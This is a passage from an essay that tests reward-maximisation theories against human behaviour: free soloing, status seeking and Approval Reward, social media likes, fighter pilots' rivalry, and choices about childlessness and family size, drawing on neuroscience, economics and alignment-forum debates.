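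Learning by trial and error makes this worse. Each safe climb produces a prediction error that depends on how the climb went, and a slip or a broken hold may lower the climber's estimate of the value of free soloing. A fatal fall can't lower that estimate, because the climber doesn't survive to learn from it. A purely model-free learner would therefore overvalue free soloing, however much experience it had. A planner can correct for this by imagining the fall. Before one of his hardest solos, Honnold deliberately pictured himself falling and bleeding to death on the rocks below. He understood what would happen if he fell, but imagining a fall doesn't show how likely it is.

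Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, simulated agents that calculated prediction errors correctly and agents that misjudged risk because they assumed they controlled their own actions, or both their actions and the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act brings a reward of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of 2,000 in the other. Its true average is about −10, but an agent that thinks it can always bring about the good outcome will estimate it at close to 10.

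In the simulations, agents that assumed they controlled outcomes took risks and kept gambling, while agents that assumed they controlled only their actions did not. Broekens and Baarslag treat fear as the expectation of bad outcomes, so an agent that gives those outcomes too little weight also feels less fear. This would explain why boldness and calm so often go together, without assuming that bold people enjoy danger more than others do.

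Honnold's months of rehearsal give him good reason to think he controls his movements, but they do less to prevent a hold from breaking. He told National Geographic that he accepts such hazards the way a driver accepts the chance of being hit by a lorry. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often holds break under a climber as careful as he is, which nobody knows.

### Wanting the climb itself

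Some climbers may want to have free soloed a particular cliff, whatever reward it brings. Honnold told Nautilus that what sets him apart is less his ability to solo than "really wanting to". He had seen photographs of Bachar and another climber, Peter Croft, high on the rock without ropes, and knew he wanted to be in the same position. He formed this wish before soloing anything big, so it can't have come from the reward of doing so. A reward theorist could answer that he already loved climbing and expected to love this too. If people learn many of their values from their culture, the pictures could have given him the goal directly.

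Honnold also climbs without a rope on sea cliffs, where a fall usually ends in the water. If he only wanted to move freely without equipment, this should be a good substitute for soloing high above the ground. He does both, so the height or the danger may matter to him as well. But he may have soloed El Capitan just because he wanted to climb that particular wall.

A better test would keep the cliff the same and offer the climber an invisible net, which they would forget about before setting off and never discover. The climb would feel as dangerous as it does without the net. A reward maximiser should accept the net, since it removes nearly all of the risk of death and none of the reward. A climber who thinks a fall is almost impossible would see little point in the net, but would have no reason to turn it down. Someone whose goal is to free solo the cliff would refuse it, because climbing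 above a net isn't free soloing.

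## The pursuit of status

A person's status depends on how much other people admire or defer to them. People spend years of work and a great deal of money to get more of it. They may do this because status brings other things, because their genes make it rewarding in itself, or because they have learned to want it, as a climber may have learned to want to climb a particular cliff.

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes shows how usefulness and innate drives can lead to similar behaviour. People don't play with loaded guns, because they have learned what guns do. They avoid large spiders, even ones they know are harmless, because of an innate fear. They stay back from cliff edges for both reasons.

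Status is useful. In a group of friends, the person the others follow gets to pick the restaurant and the topic of conversation, so anyone who cares about food or conversation has a reason to want to lead. A boss who can fire people leads by dominance, meaning others give way out of fear. A rock star has prestige, meaning others want to follow her because they admire her. Byrnes thinks that usefulness explains only part of the appeal and that people also have innate drives to feel admired and to feel feared.

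People compete for status even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. If they wanted status only for the other things it brings, they should stop caring about it when it brings nothing else. They might be repeating behaviour that was rewarded elsewhere, but a learner should eventually stop if that behaviour kept going unrewarded.

### How genes could make people care about their standing

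An innate desire for status is hard to explain. In a November 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*), the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says it is "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". A desire for food that smells good is much easier to understand, because smell is a chemical signal and the genes only have to connect the cells that detect it to the dopamine neurons.

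The body has no sensor for social standing. To notice a snub from a colleague, a person has to recognise the colleague, interpret a remark and remember how the colleague treats everyone else. The brain learns to do most of this after birth, so genes can't specify which cells will respond to a snub. Sutskever still feels strongly that the desire for status is innate, because even people with unusual mental conditions tend to care how others see them.

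He considers whether genes make activity at a certain brain location rewarding, since brain regions sit in roughly the same place in everyone, but he rejects the idea. Some people lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, and the usual regions all develop in the remaining half. If the desire depended on a fixed location, many of these people should have lost it.

In a later interview with Patel (*Adam Marblestone*), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone says that Byrnes has an answer. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, and a steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes largely hard-wire the steering part, which produces innate reactions and rewards. It also has simple senses of its own, including a visual area that can detect faces and threats.

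Marblestone explains the idea with a spider. When something small and dark moves quickly towards a person, the steering part makes them flinch, and the flinch brings negative reward. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch. This predictor can use anything the person knows, so before long the word "spider" is enough to set it off, although no gene specifies that word.

Status could work the same way. The steering part might respond to a few crude signs that somebody nearby is friendly or important, while a predictor learns what tends to go along with those signs. Marblestone gives the example of feeling embarrassed at the thought that Yann LeCun, a famous AI scientist, might hear him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. Podcasts did not exist when the steering part evolved, but Marblestone's brain has learned that annoying an important person in his field predicts the kind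 of reaction that his steering part treats as bad. The cells that matter for status are the ones this predictor comes to rely on, wherever they are, so losing half the brain need not remove the desire for status.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a girl's parents always smile when they say "well done". Her steering part responds to the smile with a strength of 1, but not to the words. The predictor gives one weight to the smile and another to the words, and adds them up. After each occasion, it adjusts both weights by a tenth of its error. Both weights start at 0 and approach 0.5, where they add up to the correct prediction of 1. If her grandmother then says "well done" on the phone, the words alone produce a prediction of 0.5. If the steering part uses this prediction in place of a real smile, praise on the phone is rewarding too.

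The example also reveals a problem, because no smile follows the words on the phone and ordinary learning would therefore correct the prediction. After twenty-two calls, the weight on the words would have fallen to about 0.05, unless her parents' praise kept restoring it. Yet people still enjoy praise from strangers they never meet. Byrnes's suggestion that the brain sometimes pauses this kind of learning would solve the problem, but it adds a second hypothesis to support the first.

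Marblestone calls the account very speculative and finds it hard to say what the next experiment should be. The salt-deprived rats provide some indirect support, since a learned predictor of this kind would explain their behaviour. But salt has a taste, so the rats show at most that brains can link a learned cue to an innate need, not that they can do this with something as abstract as a reputation.

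### Approval as an innate reward

Byrnes thinks an innate reward for approval drives much status seeking. He proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces what he calls Approval Reward when a person senses that somebody feels good about them, and negative reward when they sense somebody feels bad about them. He admits scientists have not yet identified some of the neuron groups this would require.

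In his account, the reward depends on who the other person is. Leaving out several details, it amounts to

reward = F × A × E

where E is how good or bad the other person seems to feel about you, A is how much the encounter stirs you, and F runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. A mild compliment from an idol can therefore bring more reward than warm praise from someone who seems unimportant. Annoying an enemy can also be rewarding, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

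This would explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore the tastes of forty-year-olds, and why people who rebel against the norms around them usually do so in a way that some other group admires.

Byrnes thinks people can get a faint version of the reward just by imagining someone's approval, and he guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. When somebody he respects compliments one of his posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he suspects that as he rereads he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He thinks pride is this kind of imagined approval, which would let people enjoy their standing when nobody is watching. This idea might apply even to Honnold, who says he would have climbed El Capitan in an empty world, but who grew up admiring other free soloists.

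If Byrnes is right, status may not be quite what people want. Someone who brings a friend good news might do it to raise their standing with that friend, or just because the friend's pleasure is rewarding, with higher standing as a side effect. Byrnes favours the second explanation but concedes that both predict almost the same behaviour.

A critic objected that approval can't explain why people began to punish those who break harmless rules. Punishing someone for wearing the wrong jeans wins approval only if onlookers already take the punishment as a sign of caring about jeans. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin in ordinary conflicts of interest. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry. Onlookers learn that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. A boy who admires an older boy can then show that he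 shares his taste in jeans by mocking someone who doesn't. The reply is plausible, but it means approval alone isn't enough to explain how people enforce rules.

Byrnes also guesses that some sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward. That would explain why they are unusually willing to try to win pity, which most people find humiliating. These sociopaths may be an exception to Sutskever's claim that nearly everyone cares about their standing. If Byrnes is right, they should pursue status when it brings them money or power and lose interest when it brings neither, which could be tested.

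### Whether evolution aimed people at status itself

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a forum post by Tyre, argues that status is important evidence about what evolution can do. According to a common view, natural selection couldn't make people want fitness itself, because it can only make them want things close to the senses, such as sweetness or an attractive body. When the world changes, people keep pursuing those things even if this no longer helps them pass on their genes.

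Tyre contrasts status with sexual attraction. A heterosexual man who finds a woman attractive usually still does after learning that she is infertile, so he desires visible features that used to go along with fertility. Tyre can't write a similar list for status, because its signs include money in one group, military success in another and scientific citations in a third. People recognise the signs that count in their own group and plan careers over decades to acquire them. He concludes that evolution made people want something abstract and use all their intelligence to get it.

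He worried from the start that this might be an illusion. People may call something "status" only because they noticed that humans want it. If human genes had produced slightly different desires, the word might now refer to those instead. One commenter points out that being groomed is a sign of status among some primates, but learning this did not make him want to be groomed. So what people want isn't status in a sense that covers all animals.

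Another critic separates several claims that Tyre treats as one. People clearly use what they know about the world to make long-term plans for status, but they do the same when they plan to have children. It is less clear that all their status-related wishes serve a single purpose or match a target anybody could define beforehand. Fitness can be defined without reference to what people want, but the critic has not seen a definition of status that does this and is precise enough to check against people's motives.

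One of Tyre's defenders points out that people seek status even when doing so leaves them with less power overall. For example, an official might give up control of a large budget for a grander title with no budget. This is an objection to defining status as a proxy for influence over the future. That definition relies on the fact that people with status can get more done, and it would mean that evolution led people to pursue a rough measure of power.

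Byrnes's theory makes a more definite prediction about cases where approval doesn't bring status. He mentions that people might become addicted to flattery from digital companions. A chatbot's praise doesn't raise anyone's standing with other people, so if people want status itself, the praise should lose its appeal for anyone who keeps this in mind. If they respond to signs of approval, many should go on enjoying it. Status would then be more like sweetness than Tyre suggests, because an artificial substitute could satisfy the desire.

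Byrnes doubts that evolution could have made people want fitness in the same way. The circuit he proposes depends on an overlap between "I am happy" and "you are happy", which both involve the concept of happiness, and fitness has no such overlap. So even if Tyre is right about status, status may be a special case.

### Paying for recognition

A more direct test of whether people want status for its own sake is to charge them for status that brings them nothing else. In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Öncüler, Huberman and Loch studied this question using a rent-seeking game, in which people spend money to improve their chance of winning a prize. The players were in the United States, Hong Kong, Turkey and Germany.

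Suppose two players compete for 100 dollars, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If both care only about money, each should spend 25 dollars. At that point, one more dollar would raise a player's chance from 50% to about 51%, which is worth only 98 cents. If the winner also gets applause and the players then spend 35 dollars each, they seem to be paying for the applause, though they might also overspend because they enjoy winning or misjudge their chances. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to compare them with others who play for the money alone.

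Even a clear result would not show whether the desire for applause is innate, and brain scans don't show this either. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) cites studies which found that social rewards involve much the same brain mechanisms as money and food. But people learn to want money, so the overlap is equally consistent with an innate desire for approval and a learned one.

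### Whether people learn from likes

Lindström and colleagues tested whether social media users respond to likes as rats respond to food. A rat that can press a lever for food whenever it wants presses faster when food has been plentiful, because it misses more food by waiting. A user who has been getting many likes should likewise post again sooner.

In a simple version of this model, the user chooses the gap between posts, τ (tau), that makes the following cost as small as possible:

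C/τ + R̄τ

C scales the effort of posting, which is greater when posts come in quick succession, and R̄ is the average daily reward the user has come to expect. The best gap between posts is √(C/R̄) days. If C is 4 and R̄ is 1, the best gap is two days. If R̄ rises to 4, it falls to one day.

The researchers analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of whom used Instagram and the rest forums about fashion or gardening. On Instagram, the learning model fitted about 70% of users better than a model in which likes made no difference. Their posts came about 18% closer together when the model estimated that recent rewards had been high. The forums showed a similar pattern, although users there had less chance of making money from their posts.

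These data can't rule out other causes. For example, someone on holiday might take better pictures, get more likes and also have more time to post. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous pictures for 25 minutes and receive likes from what they took to be other users. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

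Those likes came from strangers during a single short session, so they could hardly have led to money or friendship. People probably learn from approval even when it is useless to them. But the participants might have responded out of habit, because likes had been useful to them elsewhere. They might also have wanted to amuse people and taken the likes as a sign that they were succeeding. An 11% difference also leaves most of their posting unexplained.

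In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Georgia Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that habit also affects how people post. Their best model combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the recent pace, and it fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. After a post did better than usual, the next one tended to come sooner, which a model of pure habit can't explain. But frequent posters relied somewhat more on habit, so they may care less about the likes on each post than people who post once a week.

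People also differed in how much likes affected them. Lindström and colleagues sorted users into four groups, one of which hardly changed its posting in response to likes. Users with many followers seemed to get less from each like, perhaps because they had grown used to getting likes. This is consistent with Sutskever's remark to Patel that people pursue a reward until they tire of it and then pursue another. He calls humans "semi-RL agents" for this reason, meaning that they only partly behave like reinforcement learners.

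### Fighter pilots and public honours

During the Second World War, German fighter pilots risked their lives competing for recognition. The German armed forces published a daily bulletin, and being praised in it by name was a rare honour. In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) used records of more than 5,000 pilots to study how this praise affected a pilot's former comrades. After a pilot was praised, his former comrades shot down more aircraft, and more of them died. The effect was stronger among men who came from the same part of Germany or had worked closely with him.

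Because these were his former comrades, events in his current squadron are less likely to explain the change. The researchers conclude that personal rivalry can be a powerful motive.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ager, Bursztyn and Voth compared pilots by skill. After a comrade was honoured, the best pilots shot down more aircraft and died no more often than before. Quartz's *German fighter pilots in WW II shot down more enemies* reports that the best pilots' victories rose by two thirds, to three a month. Average pilots shot down only a few more aircraft, but their death rate rose significantly.

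A reward maximiser might react to a comrade's honour because it showed that such honours were within reach. This would also explain why men from the same region responded more, since the success of someone similar is better evidence of one's own chances. But an average pilot should have realised that his chances were still poor. If he took greater risks for a few extra victories, he may have overestimated his skill, or he may have cared about falling behind his comrade, regardless of his chances of an honour.

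Juechems and Summerfield's setpoint theory can explain the rivalry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot is 1 unit short of the standing he wants and 3 units short of the safety he wants. His distance from his goals is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. A risky attack would raise his standing by 1 unit and lower his safety by half a unit, leaving him √(0² + 3.5²) = 3.5 units away, so he doesn't attack. Then the bulletin honours his old comrade, and he raises his target for standing by 3 units. His distance is now √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the same attack would reduce it to √(3² + 3.5²), or about 4.6. He now attacks, even though the danger and the benefit are the same as before.

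A reward theorist can account for this result by assuming that a pilot's reward depends on how he compares with his friends, which researchers can measure. Honouring a stranger should then affect him much less than honouring a friend.

A maximiser also has less to lose by taking risks in wartime. If a pilot already has a 5% chance of dying each month and the war goes on indefinitely, he can expect to live about 20 more months. An extra 1% chance of death then takes 0.2 months, or about six days, off his life expectancy. For a civilian with 50 years left, the same risk would take off six months. So a pilot could accept dangers that would look absurd in peacetime without wanting recognition any more than other people do. That doesn't explain why the pilots took more risks after a comrade was honoured, but it helps to explain how a few words in a bulletin could have had such an effect.

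### People who die for recognition and people who shun it

The pilots accepted a greater risk of death, but most presumably hoped to survive. A soldier who volunteers for a mission he knows will kill him is harder to explain. If he wants glory only for what it can bring him, he is making a mistake, because he won't be alive to benefit from it, although his family might.

Approval Reward may explain this, because imagining admiration is rewarding before he dies. But he could imagine it and still stay at home. A maximiser would have a reason to go only if staying alive looked bad enough. Suppose refusing would bring him a shame of −1 in every period from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, living would score −10 and dying would score 0, so he would go. If the shame lasted only five periods and life then brought +1 in each period, living would score about +1.8, and he should refuse unless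 the imagined glory was worth more than that. Most shame fades, so a maximiser who forecast his feelings well would seldom die for recognition. One who couldn't imagine recovering from disgrace might do it more readily.

If the soldier has instead learned to want people to remember him as brave, his death achieves what he wanted, and he needn't experience any reward for it. This is consistent with Turner's account and with the argument that people take many of their values from their culture. If either is right, such deaths should occur mainly where people often hear about heroes who died in the same way.

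People who shun recognition could have the same drive as people who seek it. Byrnes thinks shy people often avoid taking the lead because they fear blame. For example, if two workers have to carry an expensive machine through a narrow doorway, the nervous one might be relieved when the other gives the instructions, even if the other knows no more about it. The nervous worker may care about approval more than most people do, and avoid leading so as not to risk losing it. Byrnes also speculates that some people react so strongly to attention that even friendly attention is unpleasant.

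Others may get little reward from approval, as with the users whose posting hardly changed with the number of likes they received. Or they may want approval from only a few people. A monk who avoids fame might care intensely about what his abbot thinks. A woman who gives money anonymously might enjoy imagining how much her late father would have admired her for it. If status is only a means to other things, the monk and the donor may have no use for more of it. If people learn their goals, both may have learned that modesty is good.

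With this many explanations available, Approval Reward could account for both people who seek fame and people who hide from it. The theory is informative only if researchers find out whose approval a person cares about before looking at what that person does. They could ask anonymous donors to name the people they most admire, then truthfully tell some of them that one of those people gives publicly and thinks others should too. If imagined approval had kept these donors anonymous, many should start to sign their names. Donors who value modesty for its own sake should mostly stay anonymous, and might think a little less of the person they admired.

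## Childlessness and large families

People vary in their desire for children at least as much as in their desire for fame. One couple avoids pregnancy for decades, while another has eight children and would welcome a ninth. If both couples choose whatever brings the most reward, they must differ in how rewarding they find children, in what they would give up to raise them, or in what they expect parenthood to be like.

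### Fitness and reward

Choosing to have no children seems to count against the claim that people maximise fitness, but not against the claim that they maximise reward, because a couple may find work and travel more rewarding than having children. Schultz's version of the reward claim is an exception, since he ties reward to fitness partly by definition.

Childlessness alone isn't decisive evidence even about fitness, because biologists also count the children of relatives. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece about a quarter of an aunt's. So a woman whose help allows her sister to have two more daughters passes on about as many of her own genes as if she had had a child. The opportunities people ignore are better evidence. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res, imagines an offer to kill you now and use your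 atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximiser would accept, but most people would be horrified.

Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed in a post that she has since retracted and renamed *Deprecated*. She knows people who plan their careers and choose their partners with future children in mind. She also thought that strange offers put people off because they involve things like brain surgery, and that most people would take a pill that made healthy food delicious. One commenter said he would take the pill, but only to lose weight and live more pleasantly, and that having more children hadn't crossed his mind.

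Commenters persuaded Tekofsky by describing what a real fitness maximiser would do. A man would donate sperm as often as possible, under several false identities if necessary. Some fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm, but even they don't seem to have spent their savings on surrogate mothers. Tekofsky had described feeling like part of an organism spanning generations from her first pregnancy onwards. A commenter replied that a fitness maximiser would have felt this way about her cousins long before she was pregnant. A cousin shares an eighth of her genes, so she should have cared about each cousin a quarter as much as about a child. Pregnancy seems to have switched on an innate drive to care for her own children.

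In the comments on Soares's essay, Quintin Pope explains why evolution didn't make people want fitness itself. Genes shape the brain's reward circuits and how it learns, and people form their values during their lives. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't favour circuits that made people value it. Another commenter objects that early humans surely thought about having many descendants or a powerful family, and that he values some of these things himself. Such a wish could lead someone to have eight children. But it differs from a wish for fitness, because a man who wants a powerful family might prefer two rich sons to eight poor ones.

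Tekofsky still expects people who want children to become more common, now that contraception lets everyone else avoid having them. Culture alone could produce a similar result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a religious community makes up 1% of a population, that its couples have six children each, and that 85% of the children stay in the community. If couples outside it average 1.62 children, the community will make up about 44% of the population after four generations, even if none of its members care about their genes. One commenter on *Deprecated* makes a similar point about the Amish, a strict Christian community in North America, who have large families and many of whose children keep their way of life.

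### How many children people have and want

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at the current rate for women of that age. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, put it at 1.62 for the United States. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration, and only one member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is above that level.

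The birth rate can fall just because women are having children later, so Kearney and Levine also count how many children women born in the same years have had by each age. American women born more recently have had fewer children by the same age than earlier generations, and the gap is growing. Kearney and Levine find it hard to imagine that the younger women will catch up.

Fertility can fall because more people have no children or because parents have fewer. *Parental Well-being Surrounding First Birth as a Determinant of Further Parity Progression* (Margolis and Myrskylä, 2015) reports that childlessness in Germany doubled from 11% of women born in 1935–1939 to 22% of those born in 1965–1969. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latin American women born in the mid-1970s had fewer children than those born in the mid-1950s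 mainly because mothers had smaller families.

A count of childless women also includes both those who chose to have no children and those who couldn't have any. Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2015), in *Fertility and Childlessness in the United States*, used an economic model to separate them. About 13% of the women in their sample, aged 45 to 70 in 1990, had no children. In the model, 8.1 percentage points of this are due to the earnings women would have given up to raise a child, and 2.5 points to poverty severe enough to prevent them from having one. Most of the rest is due to natural sterility. If the model is right, more women seem to have been childless by choice than for any other reason, even in a generation that mostly married.

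People also say they want fewer children than they used to. *Falling Fertility*, which uses surveys from several countries, reports that the average ideal number fell from 2.42 in 2012 to 2.31 in 2022. Over a similar period, the share of people who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28% to 21%. The average ideal is still above the replacement level of 2.1, but fertility in nearly every rich country is below that level. People may be failing to get what they want, or they may leave out the drawbacks of having children when they state their ideal in a survey. A reward maximiser would include those drawbacks when deciding how many children to have.

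### The price of a child

Gary Becker applied economics to family size before he and Stigler argued that people's tastes hardly differ. In his account, children give their parents satisfaction for years, take money and time, and sometimes earn money for their parents. Parents can have more children or spend more on each. Higher wages let them afford more children but also raise the price of each one, because a parent gives up more pay for every hour spent at home.

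Baudin and colleagues test how much this can explain by giving every man and woman in their model the same preferences. Each person's satisfaction is

ln(c) + ln(n + ν)

where c is how much the person consumes, n is the number of children, and ν (nu) is a constant that is the same for everyone. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra child adds less satisfaction than the one before. Without ν, having no children would score minus infinity, and nobody would ever choose it.

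Suppose, with invented numbers, that ν is 14, each child takes up a tenth of a woman's working time, and she has an income of 1 in addition to her wages. If she could earn w by working full time, and we leave out any husband, the best number of children for her is

n = 5(1 + 1/w) − 7

A woman should have eight children if w is 0.5, three if it is 1, and none if it is 2.5. Each child costs her 0.05 in lost wages when w is 0.5, and would cost her 0.25 when w is 2.5. Women with the same tastes may therefore have eight children or none, depending on w.

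In the full model, higher wages don't always mean fewer children, because a woman can have children only if she reaches a minimum level of consumption. Baudin and colleagues include this minimum because the very poor suffer more from malnutrition and disease, which reduce fertility, and may not have a safe home for a child. The model therefore predicts that childlessness will be most common among the least and most educated women. Among married women in the 1990 census, 8.8% of those with no schooling were childless. The figure fell to 5.9% for those who had left school after grade 11 and rose to 19.1% for those with doctorates. Married mothers with no schooling had 4.9 children on average, while those with doctorates had 2.4.

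This is a much stricter test than explaining one couple at a time, because the researchers had to match 72 figures by adjusting 11 numbers. When they also fed in changes in education and productivity over time, the model roughly reproduced the fall in fertility among American women born between 1871 and 1964, along with a fall and later rise in childlessness.

But four out of five married women with doctorates did have children. To explain why women with the same education made different choices, the model assigns each woman a random husband and a random amount of non-wage income. Baudin and colleagues estimated this income, rather than measuring it, by fitting the model to the census figures. It came out as large as wages on average, which they admit seems high unless it includes gifts, inheritances and benefits. Some of the differences the model attributes to this income may instead reflect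 how much women wanted children. The researchers also take education as given, and they acknowledge that a woman who longed for children might have left school early to have them.

### Whether priorities have changed

The price of women's time explains recent changes in fertility less well. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) accept that explanations in Becker's tradition fit the long fall in fertility as countries grew richer, but say that these explanations fail to show why rich countries have recently diverged. Kearney and Levine point out that rich countries where more women work no longer have lower fertility. The Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility decline is broad based across education levels* reports that births have fallen at similar rates among American women with and without degrees. A growing number of graduates therefore can't explain the fall within both groups.

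Governments' attempts to lower the price of having children have also had small effects. A review of two dozen studies, cited by Kearney and Levine, implies that raising household income by 10% raises birth rates by between 0.5% and 4.1%. If every American household with a woman of childbearing age received $8,500, the fertility rate would rise from 1.62 to at most 1.69. Longer paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria did not change how many children women eventually had.

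These results are compatible with reward maximisation. If a third child would leave most couples much better or much worse off, a modest payment will change the decision only for the few who were almost undecided. Housing seems to matter more to some couples. One study found that a $10,000 rise in house prices was followed by 5% more births among homeowners and 2.4% fewer among non-owners.

Kearney and Levine conclude that younger generations give parenthood a lower priority. In a 2023 survey of American adults, 71% said that a career they enjoyed was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, 61% said the same about close friends, and 26% about having children. *Falling Fertility* found that people increasingly see children as interfering with their parents' freedom, and that this is one reason they want fewer.

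A change in priorities is hard to reconcile with a fixed reward function. The innate parts of that function can't have changed much in a generation or two, so a defender of the theory has to find some other difference between today's young adults and their grandparents. Life without children may have improved. Kearney and Levine mention cheaper travel, more entertainment and more satisfying careers. If the reward from a childless life has risen from 8 to 12 while the reward from parenthood has stayed at 10, a maximiser will now choose childlessness with the same reward function.

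Another candidate is approval. If approval is innately rewarding, as Byrnes thinks, then a large family brings more reward in a community that admires large families. Some evidence suggests that other people influence how many children someone has. Kearney and Levine cite studies in which workers had fewer children after their colleagues had fewer, and in which Brazilian soap operas about small families reduced births. Papal statements encouraging people to have children seem to have increased births. But all of this would also happen if people learned from others what kind of life to want.

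Economists usually avoid explaining behaviour by a change in preferences. *The economics of fertility in high-income countries* (2025), a blog post, quotes Kearney and Levine's own warning that such a change "can explain virtually anything". They therefore look for measurable causes, such as peers, media and religion. A reward theorist who relies on approval as an explanation also needs to identify measurable causes.

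The timing of the decline could fit either the theory that early rewards shape people's desires or the theory that people maximise reward. Births are falling because each new generation behaves differently, and women in their thirties respond little to new incentives. They may have formed their desires when they were younger, but they have also chosen a career, a partner and a place to live. A woman who has spent ten years becoming a surgeon has more to lose from a break than she did at 18, so a maximiser could also respond less with age.

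A couple may have a different number of children than either partner would have chosen alone. Goldin (2025) argues in *The Downside of Fertility* that women gain more than men from abandoning traditional roles. Where men seem unlikely to change, some women with careers have no children, and others delay until it is too late. Kearney and Levine also cite a study that found couples were likely to have a child only if both partners wanted one. If each partner has a 60% chance of wanting another child, and their wishes are unrelated, both will want one only 36% of the time. The couple's joint decision therefore can't properly test a theory about what one person finds rewarding.

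### What parents learn from a first child

If people learn from reward, those who have a bad time with their first child should be less likely to have a second. Margolis and Myrskylä tested this using a German survey that asked the same people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They followed 2,016 people from at least three years before their first child, and 58% of them had a second child during the study.

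The researchers compared each parent's highest score, from two years before the birth to the year of the birth, with their lowest score in the year of the birth or the year after. The score did not fall for about 27% of parents, and it fell by three points or more for 17%. After allowing for differences in age, education, income, work and partnership, the researchers estimated that 60% of parents with no drop had a second child within five years, compared with 50% of those with a drop of three points or more. Smaller drops made no clear difference.

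The drop in satisfaction predicted whether parents had a second child, but the level of satisfaction did not. We would expect roughly this if people learn from prediction errors. Suppose one woman's satisfaction rises to 9 during pregnancy and falls to 6 after the birth, while another's stays at 6 throughout. Only the first has reason to be disappointed, although both end up equally satisfied. But nobody asked these parents what they had expected, so the drop is at best a rough substitute for a prediction error.

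The researchers' measure also picks up ordinary ups and downs. It compares each person's best year with their worst, so anyone whose answers vary a lot will seem to have had a bad experience. The average drop by this measure was 1.4 points, but average satisfaction fell by only about 0.3 points between the year of the birth and the year after. An illness or a failing relationship could also make a parent less satisfied and less willing to have another child, although the researchers did take account of whether parents had a partner.

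The effect was stronger among parents who were at least 30 or had more education. Women had larger drops than men, but a drop of the same size had about the same effect for both. Luppi and Mencarini's *Parents' subjective well-being after their first child and declining fertility expectations* also links well-being after the first child to how many more children parents expect to have.

So parents probably learn from experience, but half of those with the largest drops still had a second child within five years. Habit learning could hardly produce a large family, because births are so rare. At the learning rate in the bakery example, a mother who had badly misjudged parenthood would still have 43% of her original error after eight births. She might learn more than this from each birth, as the mice learned more from each reward when rewards came further apart. Parents can also think about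 what went wrong and plan accordingly.

Some parents seem to ignore a bad experience because they already know what size of family they want. Margolis and Myrskylä describe interviews with Australian parents, two-thirds of whom planned fewer children after a difficult first year. The interviewer thought the experience mattered less to people who had wanted a particular family size all their lives. This fits Juechems and Summerfield's theory that people try to reach a setpoint. A couple who have always wanted four children may get through two miserable years with their first baby because they still want three more. A maximiser might do the same if it expected older children to be rewarding enough to make up for those years.

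### Mothers of many children

Parents of large families might be the people who enjoy parenthood most. Studies that follow people over time have found that happiness tends to rise around a first birth and, to a lesser extent, a second, but not around a third. If this is also true of later births, couples who have eight children probably don't keep having them for the lift in mood that the first brought. They might still be unhappier if they stopped, as Becker and Murphy say addicts would be without their drug.

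The economist Catherine Pakaluk interviewed mothers of five or more children for a book published in 2024. Unlike birth rates, interviews can reveal what these women believe they gain, but they can't show which of a woman's reasons led her to have so many children. A mother of five might say that every child is a gift, but many women who stopped at two might say the same. To find out whether this belief affects family size, a researcher would need to ask women about it before they had children and then count how many each had.

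Parents who have a bad experience are also more likely to stop having children, so mothers of many children are unusually contented as a group. Suppose that half of all mothers find parenthood easy and half find it hard, and that after each birth 60% of the first group and 50% of the second have another child. Among mothers who reach eight children, those who find parenthood easy would outnumber the others by about 3.6 to one. The true ratio is unknown, since Margolis and Myrskylä studied only the step from one child to two and expect other things to matter for later births. But a childless woman who asks a mother of eight what parenthood is like will probably get too favourable an answer.

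### Whether anyone can predict parenthood

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know beforehand what having a first child will be like for them. People without children can read about sleepless nights and watch their friends cope, but they can't tell from this how it will feel to love their own child. Having a child may also change what they care about. Paul concludes that they can't assign a value to becoming a parent. If she is right, nobody can decide whether to have a first child by working out which option would bring more reward.

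One reply is that a maximiser can estimate the reward of parenthood without knowing how it feels. Suppose a man finds that, of people like him, 60% get a reward of 10 from parenthood and 40% get −5. His expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, which he can compare with what he expects from a childless life. Paul objects that deciding this way means setting aside his own view of what matters and treating himself as an average member of a group. That may be a bad way to choose how to live, but he could still do it. The harder problem is that nobody can measure other people's rewards directly, so he has to rely on what they tell him.

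Paul's argument also applies less to later children. Margolis and Myrskylä call having a second child a more informed decision than having a first. They point out that parents' experience with the first child would hardly affect their plans if they had predicted it well. It does affect their plans, which suggests that many first-time parents were partly guessing. People who never have children don't get the same chance to correct their guess, so a woman who wrongly expects to hate parenthood may keep believing this for life.

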